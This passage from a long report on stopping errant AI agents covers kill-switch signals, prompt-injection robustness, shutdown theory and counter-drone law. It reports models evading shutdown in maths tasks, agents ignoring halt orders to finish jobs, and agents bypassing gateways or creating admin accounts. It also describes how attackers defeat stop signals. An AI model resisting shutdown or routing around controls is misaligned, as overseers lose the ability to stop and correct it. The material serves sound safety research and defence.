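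The researchers ran each combination only once, so the gap between 47.1% and 46.3% does not show that the learned signal beats the false system message. They tested only web tasks, and they measured losses on harmless tasks only for GPT-5.2. Gemma 4, which mostly ignored the signals during harmful tasks, might also ignore them during harmless ones.

### The more hopeful version of January 2026

An earlier version of the same work reached a much more optimistic conclusion. In *AI Kill Switch for malicious web-based LLM agent* (2025, revised January 2026), Lee and Park reported that learned signals made malicious agents refuse more than 80% of the time, compared with 13.2% without a signal. They also reported in the abstract that benign agents suffered no significant loss of performance.

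The results for benign agents in the full text were less reassuring. When Lee and Park added their signals to a standard set of harmless web tasks, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 13.1% to 4.4%, a loss of two-thirds and close to the 72% in KillBench. They then had an AI model reword the signals to spare benign agents. This removed the significant loss, but refusals of harmful requests fell by more than 10% on three models.

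This looks like a good trade-off, and it's the best evidence so far that a text signal could be made more selective. But the agent is a poor test subject because it fails 87% of its tasks anyway and so has little performance to lose. Testing the reworded signals on a model like GPT-5.2 would be much more informative.

The two tests differ in several ways, so the fall from over 80% to 47.1% doesn't show that newer models are less obedient. The earlier test covered three kinds of harm, with a signal for each, and Lee and Park chose the signals using some of the models they later tested. KillBench used the same text for every kind of harm, added five more kinds, and included an agent ordered to ignore signals. It also counted only cases where the agent halted promptly, whereas the earlier test counted any explicit refusal.

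Lee and Park had already seen that attackers could adapt. When they gave the malicious agent a countermeasure, it collected personal data 79% of the time despite the signal. The countermeasure made each page about three times slower to process and 32% more expensive, which they considered a strong deterrent. That might deter someone trying to scrape millions of pages for very little money, but someone running a profitable scam could easily afford a 32% increase.

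### Notices and halt orders on a server

Nobody seems to have replicated KillBench independently. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) is the closest test on another kind of agent, one that logs in to a server and types commands. The agents' tasks were harmless, such as checking free disk space.

In one experiment, a notice at login told AI agents to leave. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini each withdrew in all 20 of their trials, GPT-4o in 75% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 55%. The open-weight model Llama 3.3 mostly did not engage with the notice. When a milder notice asked agents only to be careful, none withdrew in the 176 trials where they saw it. The agents could therefore tell an order to leave from a warning, a distinction that KillBench's learned signal gave agents no chance to make.

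Orders to halt in the middle of a task worked less well. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini carried on in all 40 trials. In 20 of these, the order arrived with the output of a command, and the agents never mentioned it. In the other 20, it arrived as a message in the conversation, and the agents acknowledged it every time but finished the job. On the same server, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, even though its order came with command output.

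An outside party such as a server's owner can add text to a command's output but can't normally write in the agent's conversation with its operator, which leaves only the channel that the OpenAI models overlooked.

The agents in KillBench stopped mid-task more often, perhaps because its best signals are much longer and more forceful than Munirathinam's order. Harmful tasks can also trigger a model's safety training, but that can't be the full explanation, since GPT-5.2 abandoned most of its harmless tasks too. The models also differ, and GPT-4o is much older than GPT-5.2. Other experiments have found that models sometimes actively resist a shutdown that would leave their task unfinished.

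Munirathinam then compared asking a model to halt with forcing it to. On a simulated task, six models obeyed a halt order in 28 of 120 trials, or 23%. A separate program that watched for the order and ended the run itself stopped all 120 runs, with no false stops in 60 trials without an order. The perfect score is unsurprising, because the program doesn't need the model to comply. The result does show that an agent's operator could make outside signals reliable by installing such a program, but a malicious operator would have no reason to.

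### The signals that companies already ignore

In commercial products, a signal may fail before it reaches a model. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) examined AI search agents, which fetch web pages to answer users' questions. The software that fetches pages for OpenAI and xAI did not follow robots.txt. None of the companies' fetchers in the test waited when a website sent the standard request to try again later, and xAI's sent several requests at the same time.

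Companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to website visits that users request. OpenAI argues that it may not, because a person starts each visit, while Anthropic says that its bots respect the file even then. This disagreement is about company policy, so it should be easier to settle than a model's behaviour. If OpenAI changed its fetching software to follow the file, every search agent using that software would comply, whatever its model.

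A better signal could also be more selective than an order to stop. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file in which a website lists what agents may do. A site could, for example, let agents post up to ten times an hour and require human confirmation for some actions. The proposal relies on many agents complying once they have clear rules to follow. Products from established companies plausibly would, which could prevent accidents such as the price-monitoring agent flooding a website with requests, but the file wouldn't restrain a scam agent.

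### Training against planted text

Text signals may work less well on newer models, because developers train these models to resist the hidden text that attackers plant on web pages to hijack agents. For this reason, Pasquini and colleagues designed their decoys to work without planted text.

The training seems to be working. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, planted text failed against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in all 129 browser scenarios the company tested. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on an external test of this kind.

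These tests used hostile instructions, so they don't show that the same models would disregard an honest request to leave. A model could learn to reject forged orders and still respect a website's rules. But KillBench's false system message is the kind of text that such training teaches models to reject, and the learned signal resembles it. The legal notice is more likely to keep working, though it halted less than a quarter of the runs on average. KillBench did not test any Claude model, so its results don't show how much of their effect these signals have already lost on Claude.

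### Traps and revoked access

Besides persuading an agent, website owners can mislead it or lock it out of their systems. Misleading agents has had modest results. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) gave eight attacking agents a decoy that adapted its replies to what they did. The agents still broke into the real target in 79.2% of runs, compared with 95.8% with no defence. Most of the reduction came from two of the agents.

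Locking agents out worked better in *Optional Traps*, a small laboratory study by Ghifiardi (2026). Ghifiardi replaced a leaked password-like key with a fake one and locked out any visitor that used it. This cut off the attacking agent in 19 of 20 sessions, and no agent obtained the protected records. Removing the leaked key without setting a trap also prevented every theft, so the trap's contribution was to identify the attacker and shut it out. In a separate cloud test, the lockout took about 0.3 seconds, and an ordinary program using the same service completed all 100 of its requests.

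Traps like this depend on honest visitors leaving the bait alone. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate AI agent had a valid key, but it found and used the fake one instead and lost its access. One case from a small model can't show how often this would happen with commercial agents. Still, the trap affected only an agent that had used the fake key, while KillBench's signal applied to every agent that read the page. Ghifiardi also limited each lockout to 15 minutes, so an agent stopped by mistake would soon regain access. An attacker would also regain access, unless someone had used that time to investigate.

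## Interruptible by design: theory and engineering

The text signals in these experiments worked only when the agent's model responded to them. Designers can make a stop more dependable by building an agent that has no incentive to resist, which is still mostly theoretical, or by controlling what the agent needs, so that the stop works whatever the model does.

### Agents that don't learn to avoid interruptions

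In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and gradually comes to favour those that earn the most numerical reward. An interruption usually reduces its reward, so it may learn to avoid interruptions without understanding what an off switch is. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot may then learn to stay indoors, although its owners wanted it to fetch boxes.

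One of their proofs illustrates the problem with an agent that can earn 1 per step where people may interrupt it, or 0.9 per step where they never do. Each step of delay halves a reward's value to the agent. Without interruptions, the first choice is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 and the second 1.8. If people interrupt at least half the time, the first choice is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account chooses the second.

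Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if its own choices still become, over time, as good as the best choices in a world without interruptions. Such an agent would keep choosing the first option and put up with the interruptions. Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns:

- Q-learning, a standard method, judges an action by its reward plus the value of the best action available next, even if the agent then does something else. A forced stop doesn't lower that estimate, so Q-learning is already safely interruptible.
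- Sarsa, a related method, uses the action the agent really took next, including a forced one. It therefore learns to avoid interruptions. A small change corrects this: after a forced action, the update uses an action the agent would have chosen itself.

They also proved the result for a modified version of an idealised agent that can learn any predictable environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run that agent.

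The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from all the others, and an agent that keeps trying every action. Constant interruptions could prevent this exploration, so in the proofs the agent sometimes ignores the button. For the idealised agent, the chance that it obeys at step t is 1 − 1/log(t + 1), or about 86% after 1,000 steps and 93% after a million. Holding the button down for a few more steps would nearly always work, but an engineer who certifies emergency stops would still object to the delay.

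The result covers few of today's AI agents. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether it extends to policy-search methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers train many language models this way. Orseau and Armstrong also intended that only people chosen by the agent's designers could interrupt it, for example by sending a signed command, and a victim of the agent is unlikely to be one of them.

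### Why an uncertain agent would leave its off switch alone

An agent that can plan might avoid a stop it has never experienced. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when such an agent would leave its off switch working. In their model, a robot is considering an action worth u to a human. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but doesn't know u. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, by proposing the action and letting the human decide.

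Suppose that the human knows u and always decides correctly. The human allows the action if u is positive and presses the switch if u is negative, so deferring is worth max(u, 0), the larger of u and 0. Whatever u turns out to be, this is at least u and at least 0. The same must then be true of the averages over all the values the robot considers possible:

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0),

where E stands for the average. The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

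Take an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

| The robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e.

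This is better than switching off as long as e is below about 0.43. Above that, the robot would switch itself off, which does no harm.

A robot is harder to stop when it is more confident that its action is good. If the action is good with probability 0.9 and bad with probability 0.1, acting at once is worth 7 and deferring is worth 9 − 11e, where e is the chance of human error. The robot therefore defers only if e is below 2/11, or about 0.18. If it were certain that the action was good, even a tiny chance of human error would be a reason to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that is sometimes right, and that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

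Outside parties are in a weaker position than the human in this model. A shopping agent has reason to suspect that a website owner who tells it to stop is mistaken or works for a competitor. If it puts the chance of the owner deciding wrongly at one in five, deferring is worth 6.8 in the second example, so the agent continues. A scam agent designed to serve its operator would have even less reason to stop, because a victim's objection is no evidence that the scam is bad for the operator.

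Later work has extended the model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is not fully rational, a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch. According to Nayebi, whose design is discussed below, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) found that giving the human more information can make the robot less willing to wait.

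Designers can't solve the problem by making an agent as uncertain as possible, because such an agent would be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows faster when the robot has more actions to choose from, and a modern AI agent has many. They also assumed that the robot can learn about u only from the human's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn about u from that source and then decide.

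### Objections and later designs

A year earlier, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had argued in *Corrigibility* that uncertainty about goals isn't enough to make an agent accept being switched off. They imagine an agent that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what provides it. The agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. It is unsure only about the means and doesn't question the goal, which is where its designers made their mistake. The off-switch game avoids this problem only by assuming that the robot is trying to serve the human's real interests and treats the human's attempt to switch it off as evidence about them.

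Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. It should shut down on command, not try to prevent or provoke the command, create only sub-agents that also obey, and otherwise do its job. They examined a method called utility indifference, which gives the agent exactly as much value from a shutdown as it would have expected from carrying on. This removes the most obvious reason to resist, but it has odd side effects.

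Suppose a coin toss will earn the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so waiting for the result is worth 5. But the agent could first build a device that presses the agent's shutdown button if the coin lands on tails. The compensation for shutdown equals what the agent expects when the button is not pressed. With the device, that happens only on heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. Worse, it would not give up even the smallest reward to make its sub-agents stoppable.

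In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three more general theorems. He says an agent "prefers" an outcome if it acts as though it does. The first theorem assumes six conditions, including that the agent has consistent preferences and looks at least one step ahead. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.

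The second theorem shows that a useful agent will often have such a preference. Suppose an agent discovers facts, and we compare six short runs, in which it finds zero to five facts, with six long ones. If the agent prefers more facts to fewer and can rank every pair of outcomes, it can be neutral between a short and a long run in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs.

The third theorem concerns patience. Suppose the agent prefers four facts today and eight tomorrow to five on each day, and prefers five on each day to five today and a shutdown tomorrow. It must then prefer four today and eight tomorrow to five today and a shutdown tomorrow, so it would give up a fact today to avoid being shut down tomorrow. A more patient agent would give up more, but an agent needs patience to be useful.

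Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this proves less than it seems to. A dog may want to eat something disgusting off the pavement and still drop it when told to. An agent may likewise want to carry on but stop when asked, because the request is new evidence that carrying on is dangerous. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also not be neutral about defying them, yet one of Thornley's conditions assumes that it is neutral about tampering with the button. The disagreement is partly about training, since Thornley doubts that developers could ever be confident that an agent's aversion to tampering was strong and general enough.

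Experiments give Thorstad some support. In a study by Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad describes, thirteen models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of them, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, evaded the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the evasion in three leading models by explaining exactly how to shut down. This suggests that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance. However, the instructions that worked came from the person who had set the task, so the results are less encouraging for outsiders.

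Thornley's preferred solution is an agent that has no preference between a longer and a shorter run, but still prefers to do well within whichever it gets. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to behave this way in simple grid games, where they collected coins efficiently but left to chance whether to press a button that would give them more time. Thorstad objects that there is no limit to how many coins such an agent could forgo, since it leaves the choice to chance however many the extra time would bring. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining such gaps in preference with uncertainty, and with rankings in which no amount of a lower goal can outweigh a higher one.

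*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds a design around a ranking like this. The agent pursues five goals in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The goals are weighted so that deference always outweighs the others. For example, an agent that acts without permission might lose 20 points and gain at most 19 on the other goals. In a one-step game, such an agent always waits for the human, even one who often errs. The 18% limit from the off-switch game no longer applies because the designer has made deference a goal in its own right.

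A second theorem covers longer tasks and sub-agents that inherit the same goals, but its conditions are extremely restrictive. Let γ be the value of a reward one step ahead relative to the same reward now, and S the sum of the weights, with the task's weight scaled by the largest value the task can have. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ). The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, w, while S is more than 4w because the first three weights are larger. Together these give

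8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, so γ < 1/9.

The guarantee therefore holds only for an agent that values the next step at less than a ninth of the present one. Such an agent could hardly plan ahead. Nayebi's design is subject to the trade-off between patience and stoppability that Thornley described.

Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every agent that someone might have modified, whether it will ever break these rules, although checks over a limited number of steps are possible. A host therefore can't rely on last month's inspection of an agent if the operator has changed the agent since.

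All these designs work only if the operator wants the agent to be interruptible. Other measures restrict what an agent can reach, so they also work on an agent that would resist being stopped.

### Permissions that expire

If an agent's permissions expire unless someone renews them, whoever controls the renewals can stop the agent by withholding the next one, without sending it a message. Blocking the connection doesn't help the agent, because that blocks the renewal too.

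The difficulty is choosing how long a permission should last. Suppose that agents renew when half the time is left, and that the renewal service fails for 20 minutes. If permissions last 15 minutes, every agent halts during the failure. If they last an hour, each agent has at least 30 minutes left when the failure begins, so none halts. But an errant agent can keep running for up to an hour after someone decides to stop it. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents took about 320 recorded actions an hour on the first day. At that rate, the 45 minutes added by the longer permission would allow about 240 more actions.

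Expiring permissions are most useful to hosts and to companies that issue credentials for their own services, because both can cut off an agent without the operator's help. They also help people affected by an agent that its operator has neglected. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post kept running for six days afterward. If a person had needed to renew its permissions every day, the operator would at least have had to decide whether to keep it running.

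An operator can defeat the purpose by automating the renewals. The agent may also hold a credential that never expires, like the keys that earlier agents left behind at OpenAI.

### One gateway for every tool

An operator can route all of an agent's tool calls through a gateway, a program that holds the passwords for the tools and forwards only permitted requests. The agent never sees the passwords, so it can't keep using them after the gateway closes. This gives the operator the same control that a stock exchange has over its members' trading programs.

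Companies already sell such products. Axios reports that Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft, can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The smaller options matter because staff will hesitate less if a mistaken stop ends one session instead of interrupting a day's business. In November CrowdStrike (2026) introduced a kill switch that controls access to AI models, and described it as a foundation for coordinated containment of agents.

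MuleSoft says its kill order works even if the agent tries to evade it. This is plausible for credentials the gateway controls, but the gateway can't block a route that bypasses it. OpenAI's agents found such a route in the shared software service. Engineers would have to find and close every such route, and check again whenever they added a tool.

Designers also have to choose whether a gateway lets requests through or blocks them when it fails. Letting them through may allow an errant agent to escape a stop. Blocking them halts every agent behind the gateway, so a single failure could affect thousands of customers.

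The operator normally controls the gateway, so a victim has to persuade the operator to close it. A bank or an email provider can run a gateway in front of its own service and close it without permission, but this protects only that service.

### Stops that reach sub-agents

Many agents divide a task among sub-agents, which may start more. Suppose that an agent starts three, each of those starts three, and each of those starts three again. There are then

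1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents.

If each agent must pass the stop command to the agents it started, and succeeds 95% of the time, about five of the 40 will keep running on average. Most of those will be in the last generation, which is furthest from anyone watching.

A central register avoids this chain. Each sub-agent receives a credential tied to its parent's, and a service outside the agents records these links. Revoking the first credential then cancels all 40. The register doesn't depend on the agents being willing to keep their sub-agents stoppable, which utility indifference failed to ensure.

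This mainly helps hosts and model makers, who can see many of the agents and keep the register. Victims also do not have to identify each sub-agent separately. But it covers only agents started through the official route. If an agent opens an account with another company and starts a program there, the register will not include that program. It also would not have helped much against the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they had started separately. Stopping one and its descendants would have left hundreds of others running.

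### Identities with someone to call

An affected third party may be helped most by an agent identity that websites can verify and a way to contact the operator. The agent's provider could sign each request, and the website could check the signature against a public list. The identifier could lead to the provider without naming the operator, and the provider would then pass on any complaint or pause the agent itself.

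Most agents don't offer this yet, but websites could encourage it by giving identified agents better access, such as higher request limits. A ban on unidentified visitors would be harder to enforce, because some agents imitate ordinary browsers and the ban could shut out people too.

A contact is useful only if someone answers promptly, and Waymo's staff did not always do so during the San Francisco blackout. The provider also needs a way to deal with false complaints, since a shop could report a rival's price-comparison agent as an attacker. Pausing the agent for a few minutes while someone checks the complaint would limit the harm from either a real attack or a false report.

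An honest operator would probably welcome such a call, but a criminal would leave out the identifier or steal someone else's. A complaint about a stolen identifier would at least alert its owner to the theft.

### A rehearsed safe state

Soares and colleagues point out that shutting down is hard to define for an agent that has already affected the world. If an agent is constructing a building, stopping its heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby. If it must first take down what it has built, parts of the agent have to keep running for hours or days. Orseau and Armstrong leave a related problem for future work, which is how to get an agent to prepare for an interruption it knows is coming but not try to avoid it.

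For software agents, engineers can do much of this work in advance. They can break a long job into steps that the agent either completes or reverses, and keep a list of its scheduled tasks and pending payments outside its control. After a stop, a separate program can go through the list and cancel what remains. The company then has to practise on a running system, because a written plan would probably have missed the administrator accounts that OpenAI's agents had created.

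A rehearsed safe state makes outside parties, such as hosts and officials, more willing to order a stop, because a mistaken stop would do little damage. It fails when the plan goes out of date, which may happen whenever the operator gives the agent a new tool. It also cannot recall a sent email or reverse a completed bank transfer, so the agent may need a delay before such actions.

### Disabling AI chips from a distance

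Some proposals place the stop in the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid "operating license", according to Axios. The licence would expire unless an authority renewed it, so a chip whose licence was not renewed would stop working even if its owner kept it offline. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need strengthening against people determined to get round them. Countries with access to such chips would also have to coordinate so that every advanced chip included the mechanism.

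Chip licensing would mainly help states, such as a government that wanted to shut down an entire data centre whose owner defied it. A data centre's chips may serve thousands of customers at once, so disabling them to stop one errant agent would wrongly cut off many others. Licensing could also be too slow for a hospital under attack, which needs help within minutes. If licences lasted 30 days, a chip would run for another 15 days on average after the authority decided not to renew.

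Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposes such controls. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips have no kill switches or back doors and should not have them. He argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government plan for encrypted phones that officials could access, in which researchers found flaws.

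The objection is partly right. Anyone who stole the licensing keys could keep forbidden chips running, and anyone who disabled the licensing service could eventually halt all the others. Owners of Deye's solar inverters and customers of the Austin car dealership found out that someone else could switch off their property. But limits on the number of commands, like those for British smart meters, would reduce the danger. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in objecting, because foreign customers may avoid a chip that Washington can turn off. A few days before Reber's post, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over suspected back doors in its H20 chip.

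American legislation on chips has focused on location. As introduced in May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act required export-controlled AI chips to be able to verify their location and directed the Commerce Department to study further security mechanisms, but it did not require an off switch. Location checks would help a state find hardware, but would not by themselves stop it from running.

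### Open-weight models on private hardware

The hardest agent to stop is one that runs an open-weight model on its operator's own computer, because neither the model's maker nor a hosting company can cut it off. Training the model to accept shutdown helps only while the operator leaves that training in place, and anyone with the model's files can alter the model, as happened with the "uncensored" Qwen model in KillBench.

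Licensed chips might eventually make it possible to stop some of these agents. A licensing scheme would not affect chips that people already own, and it would probably exempt ordinary home computers, which can run smaller models. The police can seize a computer if they know where it is and have jurisdiction there, but the operator may have copied the files elsewhere.

What remains is the agent's dependence on other people's services. When a provider closes an account that a scam agent uses, the agent will try to open another, so the result depends on how fast each side works. Suppose that providers take two days to notice and close an account, and the agent needs an hour to replace it. The agent is active for

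48 ÷ (48 + 1) ≈ 98% of the time.

If providers close the account within an hour, this falls to 50%. If a new account also takes nine hours to obtain, for example because the provider checks the applicant's identity, the figure falls to 10%. Slower sign-ups would also inconvenience honest customers, so providers might apply the full check only to accounts that send many messages or move large sums.

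## The law on interfering with someone else's machine

If an errant agent's operator won't stop it and no provider closes its accounts, a skilled victim might consider breaking into the computer it runs on. That is usually a crime in the United States, and so is stopping someone else's drone. But for drones, Congress has made exceptions, first for a few federal departments and then for local police.

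### Why stopping a drone is normally a crime

Under American law, a drone is an aircraft, its control system may be a "protected computer", and its radio link carries communications, so a single attempt to stop it can break several laws. The Department of Justice (2020) and three other agencies explained most of these laws in an advisory for police forces and private site owners. The last row of the table covers the ban on jamming in Section 333 of the Communications Act.

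| Law | What it forbids | How someone stopping a drone might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Sabotage Act | Damaging, destroying or disabling an aircraft | Shooting the drone down |
| Aircraft Piracy Act | Seizing or controlling an aircraft with "wrongful intent" | Taking over its controls |
| Wiretap Act | Intercepting the content of electronic communications | Reading the data on its radio link |
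| Pen-register law | Recording or decoding signalling data, such as a device's serial number | Identifying the drone from its signal |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) | Accessing a computer without authorization to obtain information, or intentionally damaging it | Sending a command that disables the drone |
| Section 333 | Wilfully or maliciously interfering with authorized radio communications | Jamming its radio link |

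A separate law on satellite transmissions could cover false or jammed navigation signals.

The wiretap and pen-register laws can apply before anyone tries to stop a drone. A stadium that decodes radio signals to find a drone and its pilot may be committing an offence. Radar and cameras are less risky because they don't capture the drone's communications. Good intentions are not a reliable defence, because the Department of Justice says that intending to take control of an aircraft without legal authority could itself count as wrongful intent.

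The advisory mostly says only that these laws "may" apply. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, called the department's analysis of drone detection "cursory and flawed" and complained that its refusal to clarify had left local police unsure of the law for years. A police chief who might face a felony charge has good reason to leave the equipment switched off, even if prosecution is unlikely.

### Who may stop a drone now

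By 2020 Congress had exempted four federal departments from some of these laws. It exempted two of them, Justice and Homeland Security, in 2018 so that they could protect particular facilities and assets from drones that posed a credible threat.

President Trump signed the SAFER SKIES Act on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence law. Route Fifty's *Defense law includes expanded counter-drone authority* (2026) reported that the act renewed the Justice and Homeland Security departments' powers through 2028. The act also widened those powers, so federal officers can now stop a drone when necessary to enforce the law or protect the public. The larger change was to let state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies stop drones too, under conditions the two departments set out in an interim rule effective from 1 July 2026.

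A local officer may act only against a credible threat to people, property, a large public gathering, critical infrastructure or a prison. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that the officer must consider all the circumstances when judging whether a threat is credible, and that the response must be proportionate.

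Officers who only detect drones and warn their pilots can qualify online. Those who disable or seize drones need hands-on training from the FBI, usually a two-week residential course in Alabama. An officer with only the online certificate may not disable a drone even in an emergency, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026).

The government keeps a list of permitted equipment types and a list of specific products that several agencies have evaluated. Until the second list includes products of a permitted type, police may use any product of that type if they have also completed the manufacturer's training.

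Before an operation, the agency must give the FBI 30 days' notice and submit a plan at least seven days ahead, signed by a senior official and checked by a lawyer. It must tell air traffic control within five minutes of switching on the equipment, and report any action against a drone within 48 hours. Knowingly skipping these notices and reports can bring a fine of up to $100,000.

A 30-day notice period suits an event scheduled in advance, such as a football final, but would be useless against a drone that appears unexpectedly over a power station. Sites that need continuous protection can therefore have a standing plan lasting up to a year. The five-minute call should help prevent confusion like that at El Paso.

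For now, few local officers can use the new power. The FBI centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by 1 July, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the country has about 18,000 police agencies.

Private owners of stadiums, airports and power stations are still not allowed to stop a drone themselves. Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority* notes that federal agencies must report to Congress on whether local police can protect critical infrastructure and, if they can't, how its owners might receive some of the authority to stop drones.

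### The dispute over jamming

The SAFER SKIES Act exempts local police from the aircraft and wiretap laws, but it does not mention Section 333. On 2 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, tried to close this gap. It waived equipment rules, gave local agencies use of the radio spectrum for 180 days, and ruled that officers who jam drones under the Act are not liable under Section 333, according to the FCC's *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats*. The ruling relies on derivative immunity, under which someone carrying out a federal task can share the federal government's exemption.

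On 3 August, CTIA, the trade group for American mobile phone companies, asked the FCC to reconsider. It argues that the FCC can't grant an exemption that Congress left out, and that derivative immunity covers only people acting as agents of the federal government. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), CTIA says the interim rule itself describes local police as acting independently.

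The other side can reasonably answer that Congress authorized police to disrupt drones' control signals, and that this power would be much less useful if jamming remained illegal. But a court might still agree with CTIA, in which case an officer with federal training and an approved jammer could be breaking the law.

CTIA's practical worry is that jamming could interfere with ordinary phone calls. It wants a monitored trial first, and a requirement that police notify the affected companies or get their approval before jamming. It also asked the FCC to apply its "stop buzzer" rules, which require a contact person who can halt a transmission that causes interference. In effect, an outside party could then stop the counter-drone equipment. The request seems modest, since such equipment has already interfered with aviation in three American cities.

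The FCC set 29 September as the deadline for the last comments on the petitions. Asking for reconsideration doesn't suspend the FCC's actions. However, the spectrum permission lasts only 180 days and expires at the end of December 2026 unless the FCC extends it. The permission also covers only products on the government's list, while the interim rule lets police use unlisted products of an approved type until the list is ready. A police force using an unlisted jammer could therefore comply with the interim rule but break the FCC's rules.

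### Britain's approach

British law also reserves most counter-drone methods for public bodies. Anyone who deliberately jams a drone's radio link commits an offence under the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006. Someone who shoots a drone down may be guilty of criminal damage, but has a defence if they believe that their property needs immediate protection and that their method is reasonable. That defence does not apply to the jamming offence.

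The Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021 lets police order a drone pilot to land. It also extended the Police Act 1997, a law on covert police operations, so that a senior officer can authorize interference with a drone to prevent certain offences. Britain relies mainly on the senior officer's judgement that the action is necessary and proportionate, whereas the American rule also specifies training, equipment and a notice period. The British approach is easier to adapt to unfamiliar machines, but it depends more on the officer being right.

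### What the victim of an AI agent may do

A company under attack from an AI agent has more freedom than a stadium owner with a drone overhead, because the agent has to enter the company's own systems to harm them. Without entering anyone else's computer, the company can block the agent's traffic, revoke stolen credentials, close the agent's accounts, monitor its own network for the attack, and ask a host to act, as Hugging Face did with Modal.

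The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allowed companies to take defensive measures on their own systems, or on other people's with written consent. It excluded measures that would destroy or substantially harm the system of anyone who had not consented, or give unauthorized access to it. Congress passed the act with an expiry date and later extended it.

Entering the operator's computer would normally breach the CFAA. The law's definition of damage includes making a program or data unavailable, so a victim who breaks in and halts the agent could commit an offence even if the operator loses nothing else. The CFAA exempts authorized police and intelligence work but has no exception for self-defence. The FBI relied on court orders when it removed botnet software from other people's machines.

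Text on a victim's own website is harder to classify. A notice telling agents to leave is probably lawful, since the agent chooses to visit the page and its operator can decide how it responds. Text designed to trick an agent into deleting its operator's files looks much more like sending a harmful command, even though the victim only posts it on its own site.

Some invented numbers show why it makes sense for the law to treat blocking and breaking in differently. Suppose that halting an attack would save a victim $50,000, but disabling the wrong computer, such as a clinic's server that the attacker had hijacked, would cost $300,000. If p is the chance that the victim has found the right computer, breaking in does more good than harm on average only when

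50,000 × p > 300,000 × (1 − p), so p > 6/7 ≈ 86%.

If the victim only blocks the traffic, a mistake might cost an innocent visitor $1,000, and the threshold falls to about 2%. Someone other than the victim also bears the cost of breaking into the wrong computer, so the victim may act on weaker evidence than the threshold requires.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how easily a defender could pick the wrong target. If Hugging Face's staff had broken into the agents' apparent base at Modal, they would have entered another victim's systems.

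### Proposals to let victims hack back

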